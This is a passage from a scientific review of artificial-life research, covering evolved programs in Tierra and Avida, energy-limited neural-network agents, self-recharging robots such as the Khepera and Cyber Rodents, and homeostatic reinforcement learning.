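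Competition between groups can also produce specialists. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, split programs into 400 groups. Each program could earn a reward for only one of five functions, and the function with the largest reward quadrupled the program's speed. At regular intervals, the researchers drew groups at random, five at a time, and from each five copied the group that performed the widest variety of functions. After evolution, groups performed an average of 4.51 of the five functions, compared with 0.77 when groups did not compete.

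The contest rewarded variety, so its appearance is unsurprising. It is more informative that variety survived when every function slowed down the program that performed it, although the average then fell to 3.66. Mixing between groups reduced the average further, to 2.99 when 5% of offspring moved to another group and to 2.05 when 20% did. Some groups consisted of close relatives that took on different roles. Others contained several lineages, and those performing the most highly rewarded functions limited their own reproduction, which kept them from crowding out the rest.

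Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) penalized programs for switching between tasks and found that division of labour evolved. When the penalty was high, many programs could no longer perform tasks alone and depended on other members of their group.

Selection can even favour a program that kills itself, because selection depends on the number of copies of its genes, not on how long any one program runs. *Suicidal selection* reports that programmed death can evolve in Avida purely because it benefits relatives. The benefit has to reach programs that carry the gene. If distant relatives also receive it, cheats without the gene benefit too, and if only near-identical programs receive it, many that carry the gene get nothing. In a related experiment on altruism, programs that had helped their kin evolved to help genetically similar programs instead once they could detect genetic similarity,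 according to MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic*.

### When selection exploits the measure

Experimenters often reward something easy to measure instead of what they want. Selection then favours anything that raises the measurement, including methods that defeat its purpose. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs subverted their intentions or exposed unnoticed bugs. Because the accounts were chosen for being surprising, they can show that such failures happen in many systems but not how often they happen.

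In one run of Tierra, a program's slice of processor time depended on the size of its block of memory, to treat long and short programs equally. After 15 billion steps, a program had evolved that was 36 instructions long but claimed a block of 72, so it received twice the processor time that its length warranted.

Similarly, in Avida's contests between groups, Goldsby and colleagues found that programs had evolved to time their work to the interval between contests. The programs performed worse when the researchers moved them to a world with a different interval, so their variety was partly an adaptation to the contest schedule.

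### Why novelty slows down

Evolution is open-ended if it keeps producing new kinds of organism and behaviour without limit. Ray's measurements, and later ones from Avida, show several kinds of plateau, although Ray described Tierra's evolution as open-ended and made open-ended evolution part of his definition of life.

Some populations get stuck because every small change makes their programs worse. In runs that favoured short genomes and differed only in their random numbers, programs stopped shrinking at 22, 27 or 30 instructions. The populations that settled at 27 or 30 did not reach 22, even with much more time.

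Copying errors can also limit how complex a program becomes. At Tierra's usual rates, an 80-instruction program averages 0.03 to 0.08 errors per copy, while a 1,400-instruction program averages about 0.6 to 1.4. Two of Ray's communities died out shortly after their dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. In one, the last few programs were producing sterile offspring. Ray suggested that programs this long could no longer copy themselves reliably.

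Another explanation is that a closed world offers a limited number of ways to get processor time. The lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced was performing all nine rewarded functions by step 306 of 344, so it had no new function to gain after that. Experiments by Chow and colleagues are stronger evidence. The number of species rose at first, then levelled off at a number that depended on the inflow of resources. Genome length and mutation rate were the same at every inflow, so copying errors can't explain why some worlds supported more species than others.

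Ray expected organisms to remove this limit, because each new parasite creates an opportunity for a new defence, which creates an opportunity for another parasite. Chow's experiments had no parasites, so they do not test this idea. In Tierra, programs could exploit one another, and the longest runs gave each program processor time in proportion to its length. Genomes in these runs stayed at around 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then grew to between about 400 and 800 instructions within one or two million steps. Ray saw no comparable jump afterwards, in runs of up to 2.86 billion steps. Interaction between programs was evidently not enough to produce major changes at a steady pace. But one jump had come only after more than a billion steps, so these runs were too short to show that major changes had stopped for good.

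The disagreement is partly about what to count. One Tierra run produced 366 different genome sizes in 526 million steps, and another produced 1,180 in 2.56 billion. The shorter run averaged 0.70 new sizes per million steps and the longer one 0.46, which suggests a slowdown but not a halt. Size is a crude measure of novelty, though, since a longer program may do nothing new. Counting species can miss novelty instead, because a new species in Avida sometimes displaced two old ones, so the total could fall or stay level while evolution continued.

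If closed worlds run out of opportunities, a natural response is to connect the programs to a world that keeps changing for outside reasons. Spore.fun, a later experiment with self-funding agents, attempts this.

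## Evolved neural networks that must eat to reproduce

In Tierra and Avida, selection changed the code that programs used to copy themselves. Other researchers make copying a single action that any agent with enough energy can take, and let selection shape the neural network that decides when to eat, move, fight or reproduce. The network uses a set of numbers, called weights, to turn what an agent senses into an action. A child inherits its parent's weights with small random changes, or a mixture of both parents' genes if the agents mate.

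### Evolution without a score

Researchers who evolve neural networks usually give each network a task, score it, copy the best and start the next generation in a fresh world. In evolution by survival alone, each generation inherits the landscape the last one left, and no one scores the networks. An agent eats to replace the energy it uses to stay alive, dies if it goes too long without any, and can reproduce once it has enough. Designers still have a lot of influence because they decide how much energy food provides, how much each action uses and how much a child takes from its parents.

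An early example is PolyWorld, a flat simulated world that Yaeger (1994) described in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*. Its organisms see a strip of coloured pixels and use energy for every action and for the neurons and connections in their brains. They can kill one another, and a dead organism becomes food. Many starting populations could not sustain themselves, so Yaeger used a temporary score that rewarded eating, mating, moving and long life. Once births kept the population going, which did not happen in some runs, the program stopped adding organisms and survival became the only test.

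Some populations ran straight ahead, eating and mating with whatever they bumped into. Others circled the edge of the world, where they found mates and the remains of earlier runners. A third type, which Yaeger called "indolent cannibals", stayed near their parents and children and mated with, killed and ate one another. They were most common when parents did not have to supply a child's starting energy, so that every birth created extra food. When Yaeger made parents supply that energy, the behaviour appeared only in occasional bursts. However, similar groups still formed when dead organisms left no food at all, so the main advantage of staying close was probably the supply of mates.

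Later organisms slowed down at food patches, and fled or fought back when attacked. Yaeger identified most of these behaviours by watching the organisms while he was still changing the program. His observations show that such behaviours can evolve, but not how often they do.

### Sensing when energy is low

Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev (2001), in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, tested what agents gain from information about their own energy. They gave some agents two extra inputs, which they called motivations. If *R* is the agent's energy and *R*₀ is a level the designers considered optimal, then:

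motivation to find food = (*R*₀ − *R*)/*R*₀, with a minimum of 0

motivation to mate = *R*/(0.5*R*₀), with a maximum of 1

An agent with a tenth of the optimal energy therefore has a food motivation of 0.9 and a mating motivation of 0.2.

The agents lived on a line of 900 cells. Resting used 1 unit of energy, eating 2, moving to the next cell 4, and trying to mate 20, even if the attempt failed. A patch of grass supplied 200 units, and a child took 1,000 from its parents. All agents started with instincts to eat grass, move towards it, mate with any neighbour and jump away from crowds. The weights on the motivation inputs started at zero, so agents could come to use those inputs only through selection.

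When grass was scarce, agents died out with or without the extra inputs. When there was a moderate amount, only the population with the extra inputs survived. When grass was plentiful, both populations survived, but the one with the extra inputs grew larger. Its agents had evolved to stop mating when their energy was low, while agents without the inputs tried to mate whenever they saw a neighbour.

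Burtsev and colleagues call this the emergence of purposeful behaviour. A more modest reading is that agents that could sense their own energy level evolved to stop reproducing when it was too low. The designers built in eating and mating, and selection linked mating to energy and led agents to rest when nothing was in sight. The published population curves are examples, so they do not show how reliably sensing energy changed the outcome.

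### Foragers that leave food to regrow

Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, gave agents no built-in instincts and started their neural networks with random weights. Up to 1,000 agents lived on a grid of 200 by 400 cells. Each agent was born with 3 units of energy, the most it could hold. It lost 0.025 units per step and gained 1 from each plant, so it had to eat once every 40 steps on average.

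An agent has a child each time it has kept its energy above a threshold for 140 steps. It dies after 200 steps below the threshold, or when it passes age 650. With the threshold at zero, an agent that never eats stays above it for only 120 steps, so it cannot reproduce.

Plants mostly spread from neighbouring plants and rarely appear on their own, so agents that strip a patch slow its recovery. Three of the five runs ended in collapse. In the run that Hamon and colleagues studied most closely, food and population rose and fell in cycles. Plentiful food let the population grow, the larger population ate the food down, and the food recovered after many agents had died.

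Two ways of foraging coexisted in that run. Some agents travelled in nearly straight lines and ate whatever they came across. Others stayed beside a patch and ate only some of it, which let the rest spread. To test this restraint, the researchers put 50 evolved agents one at a time into small worlds with different amounts of food. They counted how often each agent ate while food was in view. Nine of the 50 ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. At the 5% significance level they used, chance would produce at most two or three such results, so some agents probably did hold back.

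These agents lose very little by leaving plants uneaten. They need only one plant every 40 steps, and eating when their energy is full wastes a plant that might have spread. Children are born in their parent's cell, so they benefit from the patch too. Agents can store at most 120 steps' worth of energy, so uneaten plants are their only large reserve.

The restraint was not very robust. When the researchers allowed reproduction in the small worlds, agents ate more as neighbours appeared, although they later slowed down again. In the other surviving run, agents stripped the map of its patches and most became travellers, with only occasional periods when some stayed in one place.

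### Parents that feed their young

Leaving plants uneaten costs a well-fed agent nothing, but giving away energy does. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, studied whether agents would evolve to do this for their young. They put 2,000 agents with random weights on a grid of 100 by 100 cells and capped the population at 2,500. The energy rules were:

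| Event | Change in energy |
|---|---|
| Birth | starts at 65 |
| Each step | −0.1 |
| Each action other than staying idle | −1.0 more |
| Eating a plant | +20, up to a maximum of 200 |
| Having a child (requires at least 85) | −30 |

An agent that acts at every step loses 1.1 units per step, so it must eat a plant about every 18 steps to break even. If it stays idle half the time, it needs one only about every 33 steps.

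The first 100 steps of life are infancy, during which an agent cannot reproduce. An infant that stayed active throughout would use 110 units. It starts with 65, so it would need to eat three plants to reach adulthood, or five if plants were worth only half as much to infants.

An agent can give 20 units, the value of a plant, to the agent directly in front of it, but gets nothing back. Agents can see whether another agent is an infant and whether it is their own child, but they get no reward for feeding it.

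Biologists explain such behaviour with Hamilton's rule, which predicts that a gene for helping will spread if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is how closely the helper and recipient are related, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper, both measured in reproductive success. A child in this simulation is a slightly altered copy of its one parent, so *r* is close to 1 and feeding should spread whenever *b* is greater than *c*. The benefit can exceed the cost even though the energy given equals the energy received, because 20 units may save a starving infant but make little difference to a well-fed adult.

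The researchers made life harder for infants in three ways, by reducing the energy they got from plants, their chance of eating successfully, or their chance of moving successfully. They ran each setting 20 times for 500,000 steps. Being fed lengthened infants' lives most in the harsher worlds. Where that benefit was larger, agents fed others more and favoured their own children more. The researchers measured favouritism as the share of feedings that went to the feeder's own children, minus the share expected from how often agents faced their children.

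The estimated benefit accounted for about 25% of the variation between runs in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale) and 12% of the variation in favouritism. The estimate compares the lifespans of infants that were fed with those of infants that were not. An infant that lives longer has more time to be fed, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit, especially where many infants die young.

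Two further experiments tie the feeding more directly to kinship. When agents could no longer see which infants were their own, the links between benefit, feeding and favouritism weakened. They weakened considerably more when children appeared at random places instead of next to their parents. Parents could still recognise their children but were no longer likely to be near them. Living close to relatives therefore mattered more than recognising them, probably because a parent that feeds the nearest infant is usually feeding its own.

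### Long journeys and attacks in large worlds

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) used much larger populations, with more than 60,000 agents in the biggest worlds. The agents need energy, water and biomass, a material they must collect to build offspring. The total amount of biomass is fixed, and agents leave theirs where they die.

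On a map with sea on one side and a beach on the other, this rule could destroy a whole population. Agents with no sense of direction wandered ashore, could not find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. In one run, the sea lost so much biomass this way that the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. When agents had a compass, some evolved to walk inland, eat the biomass left by dead agents and return to the water. The researchers called this mining and counted it as occurring when loose biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak.

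The results for four runs of each type were:

| Cells per side | Mining, with compass | Extinct, with compass | Mining, no compass | Extinct, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

A larger set of 192 runs compared two of these world sizes. Populations in the 512-cell world died out at about one twenty-fifth the rate of those in the 128-cell world and began mining at about six times the rate.

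A large world might do better only because it contains more agents, and so more chances of a useful mutation. To test this, the researchers divided the same total area and number of starting agents into 4 large worlds, 16 medium ones or 64 small ones. Mining appeared in all the large worlds and 15 of the medium ones, but was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out first. In *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), Aaron Walsman, who led the project at Harvard's Kempner Institute, says that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out early and has more time to recover.

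In an all-ocean world, the researchers allowed attacks and compared agents that could see the 7 by 7 block of cells around them with agents that could sense only their own cell. When the world was 512 cells on each side, sighted populations averaged about 16,300 agents and blind ones about 7,300. Sighted agents moved less and ate more. They spent 1.5% of their steps attacking, compared with 4.5% for blind agents, but killed about twice as many agents per attack.

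Bejjani and colleagues interpret these precise attacks as specialised predation. A high kill rate alone does not establish this, because in the 128-cell world some blind populations killed more agents per attack than sighted ones did. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where an attack could hardly miss. The kill rate also does not show whether the attacker went on to eat what its victim had carried.

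There is better evidence that how often agents fought depended on how much they gained from it. A normal attack killed its target outright. When the researchers halved the damage, agents evolved to attack less often and populations grew larger.

### Evolved rewards and fear of predators

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), agents inherit the rewards they learn from, not their behaviour. Each newborn starts with a random network and learns by reinforcement. The rewards depend on eating, effort, and how close the nearest prey and predator are. The strength of each reward starts near zero and can evolve to be positive or negative.

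The reward for eating became strongly positive in both prey and predators. Selection therefore produced something close to an upkeep objective, although the agents were rewarded for meals and not for their energy level itself. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which the researchers treat as fear. In two of the five main runs, however, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong positive reward for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that these prey had come to defend themselves by living in groups instead of escaping individually. In another run, a lineage that formed groups coexisted with one that turned away from predators.

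Prey developed stronger fear when predators had wider mouths, which made prey easier to catch. Fixed pits that took 10 units of energy from an agent did not produce fear, even though prey typically held only 10 to 20 units. Unlike pits, predators move and kill outright, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

### Tools and a charge for processing information

In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) added robots that agents can program by sending them messages. The robots use no energy and can move, push agents or make land produce more food. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, diagonal stripes of productive land formed, and agents and robots travelled along them. The population's energy use rose sharply, then fell when the stripes collapsed.

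Lu and colleagues describe this as basic agriculture and tool use. The robots did more to improve the land while the stripes existed, but that alone does not show that the agents' messages caused the stripes. They left for later work any experiments that switch off parts of the system, and they warn that results vary wildly with the starting conditions. They also showed that the robots could in principle carry out any computation, but they designed those programs by hand.

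Agents can also evolve to do less processing when it uses up their energy. In *Information-driven evolution in energy-constrained cellular automata* (2026), each cell of a grid has a simple controller that uses energy in proportion to its Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied its internal states are. A controller that stays in one state has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its time equally among four states has 2 bits. Over long runs, selection favoured stable, low-entropy controllers, and cells with more varied controllers died sooner.

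Both results are expected, because varied controllers use up their energy faster, but they show that evolution under an energy budget need not produce more complex agents. Larger brains also used more energy in PolyWorld, but its organisms could make up for this if a better brain helped them find more food or mates.

### Which behaviours recur

Agents evolved to seek food throughout these simulations, because a lineage that fails to eat dies out. They also repeatedly evolved to save energy. Burtsev and colleagues' agents rested when they saw nothing, some of Hamon's waited beside plants, and the sighted agents in the large ocean worlds moved less than the blind ones. Populations rose and fell with their food in Hamon's main run and in JaxLife with 256 agents, and prey and predator numbers cycled in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation. In PolyWorld and the large ocean worlds, agents could choose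 whether to attack their own kind, and killing evolved in both.

Feeding the young and using robots each appeared in only one system. These behaviors may not be rare, since the other systems had no programmable robots and no action for feeding another agent. Deliberately leaving food to regrow also appeared in only one system, where it lasted in one of the two surviving runs and was rare and brief in the other. It could not have benefited agents in the world of Taylor-Davies and colleagues, where plants sprout at random and an uneaten plant does not spread.

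Hoarding had little chance to evolve. PolyWorld, Hamon's simulation, the feeding study and the large worlds all limit how much an agent can store. Even below those limits, an agent can often spread its weights further by using surplus energy to produce children than by keeping it.

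## Robots that must find their own power

A battery-powered robot has to reach a charger despite noisy sensors and slipping wheels, and the trip takes time away from its work. By the end of 1949, the neurologist W. Grey Walter had built two machines meant to do this, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Each had three wheels, a light sensor, a touch sensor and a circuit with two vacuum tubes.

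### The tortoises and the basic cycle

In the dark, a robot tortoise moved slowly while its light sensor turned in circles. Moderate light stopped the turning, so the tortoise drove towards the light (Walter, 1953, *The Design of M. Speculatrix*). Very bright light started the turning again, so the tortoise swerved away.

Walter put a bright light in the hutch that held the charger. A robot tortoise with a full battery would approach the hutch and then turn away. He expected a low battery to weaken the circuit's response to light, so that the tortoise would keep going and enter the hutch. The design needed no separate sensor for charge.

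There is little evidence that Grey Walter's tortoises returned to their hutch because their batteries were low, as they were designed to do. *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a page on an enthusiast's website, reports no record of the mechanism working, either in the original robots or in a restored tortoise and modern replicas. A newsreel shows one tortoise, Elsie, heading straight for the hutch, but Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, concludes that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the shot. A long-exposure photograph shows Elsie finding and entering the hutch, but it can't show whether a low battery was the reason.

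McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, called the sequence of working, finding fuel and refuelling a "basic cycle". A robot is self-sufficient if it can keep repeating this cycle without running out of energy. The simplest rule is to stop working when charge falls to a fixed threshold, such as 20%. McFarland and Spier studied a rule that combines the robot's energy deficit with the strength of the cue that fuel is nearby. A robot using such a rule might top up at 60% charge if it passes a charger, but ignore one across the room.

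### A robot that evolved to recharge

Walter designed his tortoises' behaviour himself. Floreano and Mondada (1996), in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, tested whether selection could produce the basic cycle without any reward for charging. They used a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 mm across, in a walled arena of 40 by 45 cm. The charging area was a black patch of floor in one corner, and the lamps on a small tower above it were the only light in the room.

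The robot's neural network had twelve inputs from eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a sensor for the black floor and a battery gauge. These fed five hidden units, which controlled the two motors. The hidden units also received their own earlier activity as input, which gave the network a simple memory.

The battery was simulated, and the robot's real power came through a cable. A full battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly when the robot reached the black patch. A network's turn ended when the battery was empty or after 150 steps. At each step the network earned:

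score = *V* × (1 − *i*)

Here *V* is the average speed of the wheels and *i* is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both between 0 and 1. The formula rewards moving fast and keeping away from walls. The robot scored no points while it was on the charging area. Floreano and Mondada added up the points and divided by 150, however long the network had lasted.

Recharging raised the score only by giving the robot more time to earn points. A network that never recharged could earn points in at most 50 of the 150 steps. With two well-timed recharges, it could earn them in nearly all 150 and score almost three times as much. The researchers noted that a robot could also do reasonably well by circling in the middle of the arena, but such a robot would stop after 50 steps.

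Each generation had 100 networks, which took turns controlling the same robot. Networks that scored higher left more offspring, with random changes to their weights. The 240 generations took 10 days, and the researchers intervened only to replace blown bulbs.

The best network of the last generation drove around the arena at nearly full speed and consistently returned to the charging area when the battery was down to about 10%, roughly five steps before it would have run out. It stayed there only long enough to turn around and leave, since charge itself earned nothing. The small reserve makes sense in an arena where nothing blocked the way to the charger.

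When Floreano and Mondada repeated the experiment with different starting weights, the networks reached a comparable level in 150 generations.

### How the network timed its return

The researchers then tested the best network while recording its hidden units. They placed the robot at four points equally far from the charging area. It avoided the area when its battery was full and drove straight there when the battery was at 12%. Since only the battery level differed, this is good evidence that the battery gauge controlled the choice.

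In another test, Floreano and Mondada switched off the lamps. The robot crossed the arena and turned at the walls much as usual, but spent its last 18 steps circling, probably in search of the light. Eighteen steps use about a third of a full battery, so they concluded that the robot normally started planning its return when it had about that much charge left, before its last turn at a wall.

One hidden unit seemed involved in the timing. Its activity stayed low while the battery was well charged, apart from brief changes after turns. When the charge fell to the critical level, the unit's activity rose steadily until the robot reached the charging area.

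The same unit's activity also depended on the robot's location. The researchers held the network's memory signals at their average values, placed the robot at regularly spaced points and measured the unit once at each. The unit's activity varied smoothly across the arena and changed with the direction the robot faced. The researchers compared the unit with cells in a rat's brain that fire when the rat is in a particular place. Battery level made little difference to the unit in these stationary measurements. Its activity was linked to charge only while the robot was moving and the memory signals were circulating.

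When the researchers cut all the memory connections, the robot could not even navigate properly. The network therefore needed its memory, but this does not prove that the one unit timed the robot's return. The only evidence that it did is the rise in its activity as the battery ran low.

### Cyber Rodents: batteries, mates and evolved rewards

The Khepera operated alone, and its network could not learn during its turn. Kenji Doya and colleagues built Cyber Rodents, 22 cm long robots that could learn, feed and mate. Doya describes how they latch onto battery packs with a magnetic jaw and recharge from them. They "mate" by using an infrared link to exchange the numbers that serve as their genes.

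In experiments with the physical robots, a Cyber Rodent received a reward for catching a battery pack and learned by trial and error to drive straight to the nearest one. The team used simulated evolution to select the settings for this learning, such as how much the robot explored at random, and then confirmed that the settings helped physical robots learn. Learning could also go wrong. MIT Technology Review's *i rodent* describes a robot that sat idle.

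The researchers also let selection shape the rewards. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival* (2011), Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had few robots, so they had each one host many virtual agents that took turns controlling it. In *Toward Evolutionary and Developmental Intelligence* (2019), Doya and Taniguchi report that 40 generations in simulation produced distinct rewards for seeing a battery pack and for seeing another robot.

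The most detailed results concern mating. Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, simulated four Cyber Rodents in an arena 2.5 metres square, with between 4 and 16 energy sources. Each robot hosted 20 agents per generation. An agent died if it ran out of energy, and its chance of producing offspring from a mating rose in proportion to its energy level.

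The researchers set a reward of 1 for each capture and each successful mating. Selection tuned extra rewards that sped up learning and five weights that determined when an agent looked for food or a mate. Agents differed most when they could see both an energy source and the back of another robot. "Foragers" always went for the energy, while "trackers" with enough energy followed the other robot and waited for it to turn round.

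After 1,000 generations, 33 of the 70 populations consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and 9 of a stable-looking mixture. Elfwing and Doya studied one mixed population closely:

| | Foragers | Trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of life spent foraging | 77.5% | 57.6% |
| Share of life spent waiting for a mate | 0.6% | 21.5% |
| Average energy when mating (share of maximum) | 0.81 | 0.77 |

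An agent's lifetime number of offspring roughly equaled its number of matings times the sum of the two partners' energy levels. That gives 10 × (0.81 + 0.81), or about 16, in a population of only foragers, and 13 × (0.77 + 0.77), or about 20, in a population of only trackers. The trackers' extra matings more than made up for their lower energy.

Foragers survived in the mixture because they did well when they were rare. Trackers followed them, so a forager got nearly as many matings as a tracker without spending time waiting. When the researchers fixed the proportions and counted offspring, the two types did equally well at about 25% foragers. With more foragers than that, trackers did better.

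Robots had more offspring when there were more energy sources, but Elfwing and Doya found no effect on which strategy evolved. Within the range tested, scarcity did not make agents focus more on collecting energy. The experiment did not include severe scarcity, because even the arena with the fewest sources had one per robot, and each captured source reappeared somewhere else.

### Robots that give rivals less information

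Cyber Rodents gained from meeting one another, but robots that share a small food source may do better if others stay away. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied this situation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, using a detailed physical simulation. Ten robots at a time searched an arena 3 metres square for a food source. A poison source looked the same from a distance, and robots could tell the two apart only by sensing the floor next to each source. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. The points were only a score, because the robots had no battery and could not die.

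Up to eight robots could feed at once. Each robot could switch on a blue light visible to the others. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but it could attract rivals, which sometimes pushed a feeding robot away. Each generation had 1,000 robots, and the best-scoring 20% became the parents of the next. The researchers assigned the offspring to groups at random, so robots gained nothing by helping relatives. They evolved 20 separate lines for 500 generations.

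To measure how much the blue light gave away, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into quarters and ranked them by brightness. They then counted how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the next brightest and so on, and calculated:

information = (*H*max − *H*)/*H*max

*H* is the Shannon entropy of those four frequencies, and *H*max is its value when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. The result is 0 if the light doesn't help predict where the food is, and 1 if the food is always in the brightest quarter, for example.

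At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so their lights revealed its position. The information their lights carried about the food's position peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. If the other three quarters were equally likely, a value of 0.12 would mean that the food was in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

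Selection then favoured robots that turned off their lights near the food, and the information in the lights fell sharply until about generation 46. When the researchers instead forced robots to keep flashing at random, the information stayed higher and the robots became more strongly attracted to blue light. Robots that could control their lights therefore evolved to hide, which made the lights less useful to rivals.

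The lights never became completely uninformative. Once they revealed little, robots paid less attention to them, so a robot that flashed near food lost less by it and the pressure to hide faded. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. About a third of the robots moved away from blue light, although on average the population was still slightly attracted to it.

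National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* called this deception. That word suggests false signals, but most of these robots stopped giving a true one. The result also depends on who benefits from the information. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) describes robots that give up some of their own chance of survival to help the robots they share information with. If Mitri and colleagues had grouped close relatives together, a robot that lit up near the food might have helped robots that shared its genes.

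### What hardware adds

These studies differ in how much of the robot and its energy was real:

| Study | Robot | Energy | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoises | Physical | Real battery | Designed circuit |
| Khepera homing | Physical | Simulated battery | Evolved on the robot |
| Cyber Rodent battery capture | Physical | Real battery packs | Learned on the robot, with settings evolved in simulation |
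| Cyber Rodent mating | Simulated | Simulated | Evolved and learned in simulation |
| Information suppression | Simulated | None, only a score | Evolved in simulation |

A physical robot exposes a strategy to details a designer might leave out of a simulation. Sensor noise and friction made the Khepera take different paths even from the same starting point, yet it still timed its returns accurately. In an earlier experiment by Floreano and Mondada, robots evolved to drive in the direction most of their sensors faced. Those that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners they could not detect.

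The main drawback of physical robots is that experiments take a long time. Khepera's real battery ran for about 40 minutes and took another 30 to recharge, so the homing experiment would have taken about six years with it. Elfwing and Doya used simulation for the same reason, although they say that behaviours from their earlier simulations had worked similarly on the physical robots. Experiments that evolve controllers across a team of robots tend to be small. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2018), a review, lists several with three to eight robots.

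The simulated battery also made the task easier because it recharged instantly. With the real battery, Khepera could have moved for at most 40 minutes of every 70, even if it found the charger immediately. The experiment therefore does not show when a robot would return to the charger if each visit meant half an hour without scoring.

When Floreano and Mondada put obstacles in the arena from the start, the robot did not learn to reach the charging area regularly. They then tried adding obstacles only after it had learned to find the charger, but after almost 1,000 hours the best networks could reach it from only a few starting positions. Floreano's follow-up paper, *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, found that evolved homing robots could adapt very quickly to some important changes, so how hard it is to adapt depends on what changes.

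More recently, Hahm (2025) evolved artificial animals with a wider range of bodies (wheeled, jointed and soft) that could maintain their own energy and reproduce, but only in simulation.

None of these experiments put robots in direct conflict over the energy they needed to keep running. The Khepera had the charger to itself. Cyber Rodents competed for energy sources, but Elfwing and Doya gave them no action for taking energy from one another. Mitri's robots could push rivals off the food, but displaced robots lost only points.

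## Reinforcement learners with internal needs

Floreano and Mondada's robot earned points by driving. Recharging earned it no points but gave it more time to drive. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, upkeep is the goal, because an agent earns its reward by meeting its own needs.

### What a meal is worth

The standard version comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, who proposed it as a theory of animal behaviour. An agent has an internal state, which is a list of levels such as energy, water and temperature. Each level has a set point, the value that is best for the agent. The agent's drive measures how far its levels are from their set points:

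drive = (|*h*₁\* − *h*₁|^*n* + |*h*₂\* − *h*₂|^*n* + …)^(1/*m*)

Here *h*₁ is the current level of the first need and *h*₁\* is its set point. The designer chooses *n* and *m*. If both are 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for each step is the fall in drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

If drive rises, the reward is negative.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) chose settings that make the calculation easy. Their set point is 0, an agent starves at −1, and a meal adds 0.1. Drive is the squared distance from the set point (*n* = 2, *m* = 1), and they multiply the reward by 100.

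| Agent | Level before | Level after | Reward for the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.5 | −0.4 | 100 × (0.25 − 0.16) = 9 |
| Nearly full | −0.1 | 0 | 100 × (0.01 − 0) = 1 |
| Full | 0 | 0.1 | 100 × (0 − 0.01) = −1 |

The same meal gives the hungry agent nine times as much reward, and the full agent loses reward by eating. An agent with this reward can therefore have enough food, unlike Sugarscape's foragers, which never stop gathering.

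These effects depend on squaring the distance. If drive were the distance itself, the meal would earn 10 at both −0.5 and −0.1. Squaring also makes the agent cautious. At −0.5, a guaranteed meal earns 9, while an even chance of a double meal or nothing earns 8 on average.

When drive is measured as straight-line distance, being short of one resource reduces the reward for getting another. An agent that is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water has a drive of 5. Eating 3 units of food lowers its drive to 4, which gives a reward of 1. If the agent weren't thirsty, the same food would give a reward of 3.

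### Why this reward favours stability

Keramati and Gutkin proved that the policy that collects the most of this reward is also the one that keeps the agent closest to its set points over time. Let *D*₀ be the drive at the start, *D*₁ the drive after one step, and so on, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The total reward is:

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

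= *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The second line follows because each later drive appears twice, as the end of one step and, slightly discounted, as the start of the next. The agent can't change *D*₀, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing the discounted sum of its later drives.

The proof needs the discount factor γ to be less than 1. Suppose an agent with a drive of 4 goes straight to its set point and earns a reward of 4. A second agent starts with the same drive but lets it rise to 8 before returning to the set point, so it loses 4 and then gains 8. Without discounting, the second agent also earns 4 in total, even if a drive of 8 brought it close to death. With γ = 0.9, the later gain shrinks to 7.2 and the second agent earns only 3.2.

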